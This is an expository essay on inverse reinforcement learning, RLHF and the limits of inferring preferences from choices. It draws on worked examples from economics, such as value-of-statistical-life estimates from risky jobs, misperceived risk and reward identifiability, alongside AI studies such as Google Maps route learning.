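*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) fitted a reward function to drivers' trips on a road network with 200 million states. The app can then recommend the route with the highest reward, which in effect treats drivers' departures from that route as noise. Learning a reward has a practical advantage over copying drivers directly, because Google can compute a score for every road once, store it, and use ordinary route-finding software for any destination.

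Full maximum entropy IRL was slow at this scale because it considers every route to the destination. The researchers used it only for the next ten steps of a trip and assumed that drivers take the single best route after that. Training was 70 percent faster, and the predictions were slightly better. They suggest that people plan this way too, weighing nearby options carefully and the rest of the trip roughly.

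The reported 16 to 24 percent gain in route quality is the relative increase in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one driven. For car trips worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8 percent to 49.6 percent, a 16 percent gain. The 24 percent gain was for two-wheelers such as mopeds. The baseline used predicted travel times plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The new algorithm beat the next-best IRL method by only 0.4 percent for cars and 0.2 percent for two-wheelers, so nearly all of the gain came from learning from trips rather than from the new algorithm.

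Much of the improvement also came from giving every road segment its own parameter, which accounts for the total of 360 million parameters. For car trips in nine test cities, a simple linear reward matched 45.5 percent of routes, and a reward with a parameter for each segment matched 49.3 percent. But these parameters reflect more than drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave it a large positive reward. This improved the recommendation, but the reward reflects the map's error rather than a preference for that road.

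The researchers accept that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want. Many drivers were also probably following the app's suggestions, because the trips came from people who had navigation switched on. A high match rate is good evidence that the model predicts routes well, but weaker evidence that it has found what drivers value.

### Learning from comparisons

For many tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a perfect one, so in RLHF they choose the better of two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset, in which someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

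In the terms of a Markov decision process, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Most RLHF methods treat prompts as independent, so there is no next state to plan for and Q is simply the reward. The usual model of the comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the logit choice model with two options and a noise scale of 1. The model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time if its reward is 1 higher than B's, and 88 percent of the time if it is 2 higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change these percentages.

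To fit the reward function, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. An economist would recognise the simplest version, which trains only the last layer, as a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. Answers have far more features than jobs do, about 4,000 for a small language model.

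Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that RLHF is not really an inverse problem, because its purpose is to train a model, not to explain behaviour. People who compare two answers also don't have to live with the one they pick, so their comparisons are closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. Developers also usually pool many people's judgments into one reward function.

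The last stage trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward function is only an estimate and a model that pursues it too hard can find answers that score well without being good. The strength of the penalty is τ, and the ideal result again has the logit form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward/τ)

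Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, the original model gives them equally often, and people prefer A 73 percent of the time. With τ at 1, the trained model also gives A 73 percent of the time. With τ at 0.1, it gives A 99.995 percent of the time. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate preference into a near certainty, and it amplifies the effect of a moderate error in the reward function in the same way.

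Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not fit a separate reward function. It uses the formula above to write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons.

RLHF became widely known in 2022 through InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Developers have since replaced some human judgments with AI judgments. When a computer can check an answer, they can use the result of the check as the reward, without inferring anyone's preferences. Researchers have also developed methods that don't assume each answer has a single score. As Liu and colleagues describe, some of these work directly with how often people would prefer the new model's answers to the original model's. This allows for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of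 scores can represent.

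## What choices alone cannot reveal

A reward function can predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what the person wants, because a different reward function may predict the same choices. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the truth only if the quantity is identified. Otherwise, it just gives a more precise measurement of behaviour that several answers explain equally well.

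Choices at a single wage premium can't separate the noise scale from the workers' price for the risk. Observing choices at other premiums can resolve this ambiguity, but other ambiguities are harder to resolve.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a worker can be in any of ten job situations, with three possible actions in each. An analyst who watches for long enough learns how often the worker takes each action in each situation. The three percentages add up to 100, so each situation supplies two independent numbers, or 20 in all. The logit formula turns them into differences between action values:

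Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = σ ln[π(a|s)/π(b|s)]

Rawat and Rust stress that behaviour determines only these differences. The model behind them uses 301 unknowns to explain 20 facts. Thirty of the unknowns are rewards, one for each action in each situation. Another 270 are probabilities that describe the worker's beliefs about where each action leads, nine for each of the 30 combinations of action and situation. The last is the discount factor.

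Even an analyst who knew the beliefs, the discount factor and the noise scale would still have to find 30 rewards from 20 numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that the missing ten numbers are the values V(s), one for each situation, which include everything the worker expects from then on. For any ten numbers the analyst picks for V, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

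Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward r(s, a) = σ ln π(a|s), which fits the choices perfectly. It also implies that the worker cares only about the present, so anything the worker does for a later benefit looks like something the worker enjoys now.

### Two workers who make the same choices

Like the earlier worker, Rosa needs an extra $1,200 to accept the risky job, which pays only $1,000 more than the safe one but leads to a supervisor's post with $500 extra. With a discount factor of 0.95, the risky job is worth $275 more to her than the safe one. Ben has the same two options. He needs only $725 to accept the risk, but he dislikes a supervisor's paperwork so much that the extra $500 just makes up for it, so the risky job is also worth $275 more to him. If the noise scale is $200, both take the risky job 80 percent of the time.

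Their choices are identical, but Rosa's VSL is $12 million and Ben's is $7.25 million.

AI researchers call the step from Rosa's rewards to Ben's reward shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It starts with any function h that assigns a number to each situation:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The middle term is the discount factor times the expected h of the next situation. Here h is $500 for the supervisor's post and zero elsewhere. Rosa's reward for taking the risky job rises from −$200 to −$200 + 0.95 × $500 = $275, and her reward in the supervisor's post falls from $500 to zero, so her rewards become the same as Ben's.

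Shaping does not change behaviour because whatever it adds to the reward for reaching a situation, it subtracts once the person is there. Over a whole career, these additions and subtractions cancel, except for −h(s) from the starting situation. The new action value is therefore Q(s, a) − h(s). Since h(s) is the same for every action in a situation, the differences between actions do not change.

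The cancellation depends on the old transition probabilities. If the employer stops promoting people from the risky job, Rosa loses her reason for taking it, while Ben loses nothing he wanted:

| Change | Rosa takes the risky job | Ben takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| The risky job pays another $100 | 87% | 87% |
| New equipment halves the risk | 99% | 96% |
| The employer ends promotions | 27% | 80% |

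An analyst with perfect data on the first row could not predict the last row or work out what the new equipment is worth, which a regulator needs to know. If each worker's price falls in proportion to the risk, the equipment would be worth $600 a year to Rosa in the risky job and $362.50 to Ben.

RLHF has a milder version of the problem. Because most methods treat prompts as independent, the ambiguity shrinks to one arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant doesn't affect a model's choice between answers to the same prompt, but because of it we can't tell from the scores whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

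Some AI methods try to separate the shaping term from the reward during learning. The simulated ant that crawled after losing two legs used a reward learned this way. Rawat and Rust point out that the method provably recovers the true reward only if the result of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. A job with a chance of death fails the first condition, and economists can rarely accept the second.

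### When the decision procedure is unknown too

So far we have assumed that people pick the best option, with some noise, and that the analyst knows this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The analyst sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

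Any reward function then fits any behaviour. A worker who takes a dangerous job for $1,000 may choose well and care more about the money than the risk. The same worker may want to be poor and dead but choose as badly as possible. Or the worker may want nothing and act out of habit. Unlike the ambiguity between Rosa and Ben, this one can remain even if we observe the worker in every possible environment, because a strange enough planner can account for anything the worker does.

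The proof takes one line, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. Most of the paper is about why the usual scientific practice of preferring simple explanations among endless possible ones doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behaviour also generates it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The silly pairs come very close to that minimum. One, for example, needs only the behaviour plus an instruction to give 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

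The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include that difference and many others like it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, but they concede that someone could rig a programming language to make it the shortest.

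Their result about opposites is harder to avoid. If we reverse the sign of the reward in the correct pair, and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Whatever a machine then does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the machine's shortfall from the best result at least half the worst possible shortfall.

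People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they did not get from observation. That seems right, and the economists' rule that people choose the best option available is one such assumption. Whether it is a good assumption depends partly on what counts as a mistake, which is a normative question.

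Nobody would seriously propose the reversed pair, but a modest error about the planner can also lead to wrong conclusions about a person's values. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it to the last one. They applied two models to her behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the paper. The second allowed that she might give too much weight to immediate costs, and it never gave that conclusion a high probability.

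Good predictions don't rule out such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply likes boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong could easily score lower.

### A biased user in one world, an unbiased user in another

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for people who learn from experience. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Before each choice, the user draws a success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest drawn rate. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. The user updates their beliefs correctly but may misperceive the outcomes.

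Suppose a worker can join either of two crews each day. Days with crew A are good 90 percent of the time and days with crew B 60 percent, but the worker is gloomy and notices only 80 percent of the good days. Crew A therefore seems good on 72 percent of days and crew B on 48 percent. A clear-sighted worker who started with the same beliefs, and whose crews really were good on 72 and 48 percent of days, would form impressions and make choices with the same probabilities.

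The theorem covers any fixed bias of this kind, where the chance of misreading an outcome doesn't depend on what the user already believes. For every user with such a bias, there is an unbiased user in another environment who acts identically, however long the observer watches, so no method that uses only their choices can tell the two apart better than guessing. Classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on simulated histories of up to 800 choices were 50 percent accurate.

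The result depends on how little the observer knows. In the same simulations, an observer who could also see outcomes did learn which user was biased. Economists who study dangerous jobs are in a better position than the theorem's observer because they have death rates for the jobs. An AI system that sees only what its users click on may be in no better position than that observer.

Confirmation bias is different, because the distortion grows with the user's confidence. A user who is sure an option is good tends to read its failures as successes, and may never abandon it. In one simulation, the biased user had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. But an observer can detect the bias by making the favourite option fail repeatedly, because a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. Biechy and colleagues proved that a finite number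 of forced failures is enough to tell the two types apart to any desired accuracy, provided the user starts out confident enough in the option. In simulations, the two types were easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer also dictated the user's choices, and after 27 when the user chose freely.

Forcing failures doesn't reveal which worker is gloomy. The gloomy worker misreads only good days, so both workers see a run of bad days the same way and react alike. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for people who sometimes mistake bad outcomes for good ones, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

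All of this concerns simulated users with known types of bias. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most real customers away, and the researchers say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. A gentler version is still useful, because showing people true evidence against their beliefs and watching how they react can reveal something that their ordinary choices do not. Even this has limits in the case of workplace danger, because economists can tell workers about accidents but cannot cause them.

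### What consistency tests can show

Economists can check whether someone's purchases fit any stable preferences. Suppose gloves cost $2 a pair and meals cost $1 one week, and a worker buys two pairs of gloves and one meal for $5. One pair and two meals would have cost only $4. The next week the prices swap, and the worker buys one pair and two meals for $5, although the first week's bundle would now cost only $4. Each week the worker could have bought the other bundle and had a dollar left, so no fixed utility function in which more is better can explain both choices.

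The general test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, checks for loops like this one of any length. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that if a set of purchases contains no such loop, some utility function explains all of them, and it shows how to construct one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to enemy radars. The observer varies a drone's movements, much as a shop varies its prices, and checks whether the radar's responses are consistent with pursuing a fixed goal.

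Failing the consistency test is informative, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The worker may have made a mistake or wanted different things in the two weeks. Passing is weaker evidence. If the theorem yields one utility function, any other that ranks the options in the same order fits the choices equally well, so the test can't show how much better one option is than another. The logit model can show this, but only because it assumes a particular pattern of noise. Consistent mistakes also pass the test. Someone who always believes a job is half as dangerous as it is can make perfectly consistent choices, and so can Rosa, Ben and the gloomy worker.

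### The economists' ways out

Because choices alone can't determine all the unknowns, economists add assumptions or other kinds of data. The most common assumption is that people's beliefs match the facts. If workers know the true chances of promotion and death, the analyst can estimate those chances from records, which removes 270 of the 301 unknowns in the earlier count. Analysts usually assume a discount factor as well. But if people's beliefs are wrong, the analyst will mistake any errors in them for preferences, so economists have also tried to measure beliefs about risk directly.

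An analyst can also assume what people value and infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues took the reward as known (1 for winning a game, 0 for losing it) and inferred what servers believe about their chances. This works because hardly anyone doubts that servers want to win. The analyst has to start with either values or beliefs to infer the other from choices.

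Even with correct beliefs, one unknown remains for each situation. An analyst can remove these unknowns by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, typically at zero. In their study of serial fiction, Lee and colleagues use stopping reading as the anchor and assume it earns nothing then or later. This is plausible for a reader who closes an app, but less so for a worker who leaves a job, because unemployment is unlikely to be worth zero to everyone.

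A model with a wrong anchor can fit the choices as well as one with the right anchor, so the choices can't reveal the error. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how such an error can distort predictions. They simulated firms that pay to enter a market, pay fixed costs while they operate and recover some scrap value when they leave. Records of entry and exit can't separate the three amounts, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. If an analyst wrongly sets the fixed costs to zero, operating looks too profitable, and the model can match the observed behaviour only with entry costs and scrap values that are too high. The model then greatly overstates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, because its firms enter and leave repeatedly to profit from the subsidy. If the analyst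 wrongly sets the scrap value to zero instead, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in data on American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching land use were zero. They added data on the resale price of land, which measures what a field is worth, including its future value, and so supplies the V(s) that choices leave out. With these data, they rejected the assumption of zero costs. The old and corrected models agreed on how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser. This is the best evidence here that anchors matter in practice, though it relies on land prices being a fair guide to value, and wage studies have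 no equivalent price because careers are not sold.

Another way to identify the reward is to observe people in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved that if the same reward drives behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or two discount factors, the data determine the reward up to a constant that affects no choice. If a second employer offered the same two jobs without promotions, workers like Rosa would take the risky job 27 percent of the time, and workers like Ben 80 percent.

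The comparison works only if the two groups of workers want the same things, and people who care about promotion probably avoid an employer that doesn't offer it. The environments also have to differ enough. If the second employer promoted 90 percent of people from the risky job, that job would be worth $227.50 more to Rosa than the safe one, compared with $275 at the first employer. The $47.50 difference is a tenth of the discounted value she puts on the supervisor's post, so the analyst has to multiply it by ten to recover that value. A $10 error in the difference becomes a $100 error in the price of the risk and a $1 million error in the VSL.

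The last approach is to leave the reward ambiguous and answer only the questions on which all the rewards that fit the choices agree. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which questions these are. The rewards agree on the effect of adding an amount that the analyst can state in advance, like the $100 bonus in the table, which raised Rosa's and Ben's acceptance rates equally, and their wellbeing too, by about $83 a year on average. They also agree on what happens when an option is removed, as long as the remaining options lead where they led before. They generally disagree about the effects of changing where actions lead, changing an unknown cost by a percentage, or replacing one group's preferences with another's. So even Rust's 1987 forecast of how often a bus company would replace engines at different costs depends on his assumptions, if the change in cost is a percentage. Assumptions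 about the form of the reward make some of these questions answerable, provided the assumptions are true.

When the rewards that fit the choices give different answers, the analyst can still report the range of answers, which economists call partial identification. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for decisions over time. If the supervisor's post is worth between $0 and $500 to the workers, their VSL is between $7.25 million and $12 million, and between 27 and 80 percent of them would take the risky job after promotions ended. A range that wide may not settle a policy, but it accurately reflects what the choices support.

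Reward learning often needs answers that choices alone can't provide. Past choices can be enough for a navigation app to predict traffic after a road closes, because the closure only removes an option. But a robot that takes over a person's job has a different body and different skills, so its actions lead to different results. Several reward functions can fit the person's choices, and those choices can't determine which one the robot should pursue.

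## Misperceived risk

Economists who estimate the VSL from wages usually assume that workers know the risks they take. If workers misjudge those risks, the estimate may be too high or too low, depending on the kind of mistake.

### How wrong beliefs change the estimate

Suppose a worker's belief about the risk of a job depends on the true risk p in a simple way:

perceived risk = a + b·p

The constant a is an error that applies equally to every job. The slope b is how much the perceived risk rises when the true risk rises by one unit. Let V be the pay the worker wants per unit of perceived risk. If one job carries Δp more true risk than another, the worker perceives b·Δp more risk, because a cancels out, and therefore asks for V·b·Δp in extra pay. The analyst divides that extra pay by the true Δp and reports b·V.

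In the running example, the worker accepts $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death. If b is 0.5, the worker thinks the extra risk is 1 in 20,000, so their own rate is $20 million, but the analyst reports $10 million.

The size of the worker's average error doesn't matter. Here are three workers who would each just accept $1,000 to move from a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk to one with a 2 in 10,000 risk:

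| Worker's beliefs | Safer job, per 10,000 | Riskier job, per 10,000 | Average error | Worker's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | None | $10 million |
| Too high by the same amount | 4 | 5 | 3 too high | $10 million |
| Compressed | 1.25 | 1.75 | None | $20 million |

The analyst correctly estimates the rate of the worker who overstates both risks by 3 in 10,000, even though that worker is badly wrong about each job. For the worker with compressed beliefs, who is right on average, the analyst reports half the true rate.

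Compressed beliefs also lead people into the wrong jobs. In the earlier menu of job offers, the first extra 1 in 10,000 of risk paid $1,300, the second $1,100 and the third $900. A worker who wants $2,000 per step should refuse them all. With b at 0.5, the same worker acts as if $1,000 were enough and takes two steps, earning an extra $2,400 a year. They would want $4,000 for that risk if they understood it, so by their own values they lose $1,600 a year. In the data, they look just like a well-informed worker with a VSL of $10 million.

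Psychologists have found something like this compression. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur, and people overstated the rare causes and understated the common ones. Viscusi (1993) gives lightning as an example of a rare cause and heart disease as an example of a common one. He draws perceived risk as a straight line that lies above the true risk for small risks and below it for large ones. The line's slope is less than 1, so workers ask for too little pay per unit of true risk.

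That conclusion depends on the line being straight, which implies that people see some danger even in a perfectly safe job. If perceived risk instead falls to zero when the true risk does, it must rise faster than the true risk at the low end to exceed it. Suppose people are right about risks of 1 in 1,000, and perceived risk grows with the square root of true risk. They would then put a 1 in 10,000 risk at about 3.2 in 10,000, and b at that point would be about 1.6. A reported VSL of $10 million would overstate a true rate of about $6.3 million. Fatal accidents at work are rare, so we can't tell from Lichtenstein's pattern alone whether the VSL is too high or too low. The pattern also describes how people compare causes of death, and they may compare jobs differently.

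### What workers believe

Kniesner and Viscusi describe the evidence linking workers' beliefs to actual risks as "quite strong". Much of it goes back to a 1979 study by Viscusi, which used a national survey that asked workers whether their jobs exposed them to dangerous or unhealthy conditions. Workers in industries with higher death rates were more likely to report danger. Viscusi also estimated the VSL in two ways, first using official death rates for all workers and then counting those rates only for workers who said their jobs were dangerous, and the two estimates were very similar.

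But a yes-or-no answer can't show b. A miner who calls the job dangerous may be thinking of a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Viscusi took the size of the risk from official figures in both of his estimates. His results are good evidence that workers can tell dangerous jobs from safe ones, but much weaker evidence that they know how much more dangerous one job is than another.

Viscusi and Charles O'Connor came closer to measuring this in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984). They asked workers at four chemical firms to mark their risk of injury on a scale that matched the official statistics, and their assessments equalled the official injury rate for the chemical industry. The match is impressive, but it tests beliefs at only one level of risk, and the worker with compressed beliefs in the table is also right on average.

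Viscusi and O'Connor then showed each worker a warning label for a chemical and said the chemical would replace the ones they worked with. The chemicals were TNT, asbestos, chloroacetophenone (a tear gas) and sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). Workers marked their new risk on the scale and stated the pay they would need. *Effects of Hazard Warning on Workers' Attitudes and Risk-Taking Behavior* reports a similar experiment in Egyptian chemical firms. Workers there gave higher risk estimates when their jobs really were more hazardous, expected more danger from products with stronger warnings, and wanted more pay when they expected more danger. This shows that b is above zero, but it could still be well below 1.

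Workers can also learn about their risk of injury much more easily than their risk of death. For every death in American private industry in 2019, there were about 180 injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day, so workers who judge their injury risk accurately may still misjudge their risk of dying.

Workers have even less evidence about their risk of cancer, which can take decades to appear. In *Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer*, James Robinson (1990) scored 231 occupations by their workers' exposure to 114 chemicals identified as carcinogens, mostly through evidence from animals. He compared the scores with the answers of 1,837 people surveyed in 1978 and 1980, 22 percent of whom reported a high level of exposure to unhealthy conditions. He estimated that this share would be 26 percentage points higher at about the exposure level of the most exposed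 occupation, agricultural and biological technicians, than in an average occupation. Workers had therefore noticed some of the danger before most laws requiring employers to disclose it existed. But roughly half of the people in the most exposed jobs would still not have reported high exposure, and the survey didn't ask about cancer specifically.

*Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* (Singleton, 2024) compared official death rates with workers' own reports of exposure to death on the job, and found almost no relationship among workers without a high school diploma. If those reports reflect what workers believe, b is close to zero for this group. Earlier work on the same idea (2021) concluded that VSL estimates for the whole population should be multiplied by at least 1.35. A factor of 1.35 would raise a $10 million VSL to $13.5 million, and amounts to assuming that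 b is about 0.74.

That multiplier is hard to rely on. In the 2024 results, the VSL estimated from overall death rates was negligible at every level of education. Multiplying it by 1.35 leaves it negligible, so misperception among the least educated can't be the whole problem. When Singleton counted only deaths from harmful substances, which people particularly dread, the estimates for more educated workers rose to $70 million and more. These workers may value avoiding such deaths that highly, or they may exaggerate the differences in risk between jobs, in which case b is above 1. If b were 7, a worker whose own rate is $10 million would produce a $70 million estimate.

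Together, the studies suggest that most workers recognise danger at work, and that some groups recognise it much less than others. None gives a reliable value of b for fatal accidents.

### The marginal worker

Viscusi acknowledged in an article for the Cato Institute that few observers would claim that all workers understand every risk. He and Kniesner argue that not every worker has to, because the wage depends mostly on the marginal worker, the last one an employer has to attract. If that worker knows the risk, the employer has to pay enough to compensate for it, and the uninformed workers get the same pay.

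Whether this works depends on how many uninformed workers there are. Suppose an employer needs 400 people for a risky job, and everyone would want $1,000 if they knew the risk. People whose b is 0.5 will do it for $500. If only 300 of them are available, the employer also needs 100 informed workers and has to offer $1,000. If 600 are available, the employer can fill every post at $500, and the VSL appears to be $5 million.

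People who underestimate a danger are the first to accept it. Suppose all workers have a VSL of $10 million, and their values of b are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, so they are right on average. If a fifth of jobs are dangerous, the workers with b below 0.7 will take them. The marginal worker accepts $700, and the analyst reports a VSL of $7 million. If four fifths of jobs were dangerous, the analyst would report $13 million. Since dangerous jobs are a minority, errors that cancel out across the workforce can still make the estimated VSL too low.

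The reply is weaker still when the people who misjudge a risk all compete for the same jobs. University graduates rarely apply for jobs that require no diploma, so their better knowledge of the risks does little to raise the pay for those jobs. Singleton's finding is therefore more worrying than it would be if the same number of mistaken workers were spread across the labour market.

The marginal-worker argument doesn't apply in reward learning, because no market sets a common price. A reward function fitted to the choices of a hundred drivers reflects every driver's mistakes.

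### Learning the risk and quitting

Workers can also correct their beliefs after they start a job. *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs* calls workers' full awareness of hazards the most controversial condition for hazard pay, and describes a model by Viscusi that doesn't assume it. In his model, workers know little about a job's dangers when they accept it, learn from experience, and quit if the job is worse than they thought.

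The option to quit lowers the pay that new workers ask for, even if their beliefs about risk are right on average. Suppose a job carries an extra annual risk of death of either zero or 2 in 10,000, with equal chances, and workers learn which after a year. A worker who requires $1,000 to accept each 1 in 10,000 of risk plans to work for two years. If the annual premium is $667, the worker expects to lose $333 in the first year, when the average risk is 1 in 10,000. In the second year, the worker stays and gains $667 if the job is safe, and quits if it is not, for an average gain of $333. The worker therefore breaks even, and an analyst who divides the premium by the average risk reports a VSL of $6.7 million instead of $10 million.

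Workers seem to leave dangerous jobs more often than safe ones. Viscusi estimated that eliminating all job risks, without changing wages, would reduce quitting in manufacturing by about a third. Robinson found that raising cancer risk from the level of an average occupation to that of the most exposed would increase the chance of quitting over two years by 5.6 percentage points.

In *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials*, Viscusi and Moore (1991) tested whether learning explains this. They followed 857 American workers from 1981 to 1983 and matched them with the death rates for their state and industry. Higher risk led to more quitting among people who had been with their employer for at least three years, but had no detectable effect among newer workers. Similarly, more generous insurance for injured workers reduced quitting only in the longer-serving group, which makes sense if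 those workers better understood how likely they were to need it.

These results are consistent with gradual learning, but other explanations are possible. People in dangerous industries may leave after several years because the work is physically hard and they are getting older. Among the newer workers, higher pay went with more quitting, which Viscusi and Moore did not expect. They suggest several possible reasons, but the result makes the model harder to trust for that group.

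Experience is also a poor guide to the risk of death. A site with 500 workers and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 per worker averages one death every 20 years, and a site of the same size with twice the risk averages one every 10 years. The chance of five years without a death is 78 percent at the safer site and 61 percent at the more dangerous one. A worker who began by thinking the two equally likely would be only 56 percent sure of being at the safer site after five years without a death. Injuries and near misses may tell the worker more, but only if they predict fatal risk.

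Economists could base the VSL on experienced workers, whose beliefs about the risk are probably more accurate. Viscusi reports that these workers get larger premiums in hazardous jobs. But many of the people who minded the danger most will already have left, so relying on those who stayed would replace some of the error from ignorance with error from selection.

### Demonstrators with wrong beliefs

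An IRL system can make the same mistake about a person it observes. Suppose a driver can save 10 minutes by taking a mountain road. The road carries a 2 percent risk of a crash, but the driver thinks the risk is 1 percent and finds the road exactly as attractive as the slower route. For this driver, a crash must be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, because 1 percent of 1,000 is 10. A system that assumes the driver knows the true risk will infer that a crash is only as bad as losing 500 minutes.

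On the mountain road, the system's choices will match the driver's, but they can go wrong when it uses the same reward elsewhere. Suppose a city route has a 1 percent crash risk, which the driver judges correctly. The driver would take it only to save at least 10 minutes, but the system would take it to save 5, because the reward encodes the driver's mistake about the mountain road as a lower value on avoiding any crash.

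The obvious remedy is to use the driver's beliefs in the Bellman equation instead of the true probabilities, but the researcher then has to find out what those beliefs are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) proposes estimating the reward, the person's beliefs and the true probabilities together. A person's choices depend on their reward and beliefs, and the outcomes of those choices depend on the true probabilities, so the algorithm adjusts all three to make the observed choices and outcomes as likely as possible.

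Joint estimation can also provide information about actions nobody took. If an expert always avoids a ledge, the ledge is probably dangerous. Herman and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem and on a task that required applying a learned reward in a new setting. The method gave more accurate rewards and transition probabilities than existing methods and needed less data.

But if the driver's beliefs can differ from reality in any way, joint estimation can't determine how bad a crash is. A 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 minutes and a 2 percent risk of losing 500 both mean losing 10 minutes on average, so the driver would make the same choice either way. As with the earlier impossibility results, the researcher needs another assumption or another kind of data.

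Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, got the extra data from tasks whose reward they already knew. For example, a driving game might pay $1 for taking the mountain road and charge $100 for a crash. If a driver cares only about the money and is only just willing to take the road, they must think the risk of a crash is about 1 percent. The researcher can use that belief to interpret the driver's real trips and correctly infer that a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes.

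One known task is often not enough to infer a person's beliefs, because their actions may fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks. They also tried limiting the beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce, so a player might confuse the effects of two buttons but could not expect either to do something impossible. In a simulated grid world, IRL recovered accurate rewards when it used the beliefs learned this way, but failed when it assumed the simulated users understood their world correctly.

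Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which players try to land a spacecraft between two flags. The fitted beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The software also used those beliefs to infer where players were trying to go and help them get there. This is good evidence that a machine can make use of people's mistaken beliefs, at least in a simple game. But they tested reward recovery only on simulated users. Outside the game, the method also requires that people make the same mistakes in the known tasks as in the ones the researcher wants to understand.

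### People who are still learning

Reddy and colleagues assumed that a person's beliefs stay fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the person is still learning which actions are best. The observer sees what the person does but not the rewards they receive.

They began with a "no-regret" learner, someone whose average loss from not taking the best action shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can find this person's best action by assuming it is whatever they did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from following this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's total loss.

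An observer may be unable to find out how much worse the other actions are, however long they watch. The proof uses someone who always takes the same action. For example, a worker who always takes the safe job may be indifferent between the two jobs or may find the risky one intolerable. Both possibilities are consistent with zero regret, so the observer can't work out a VSL.

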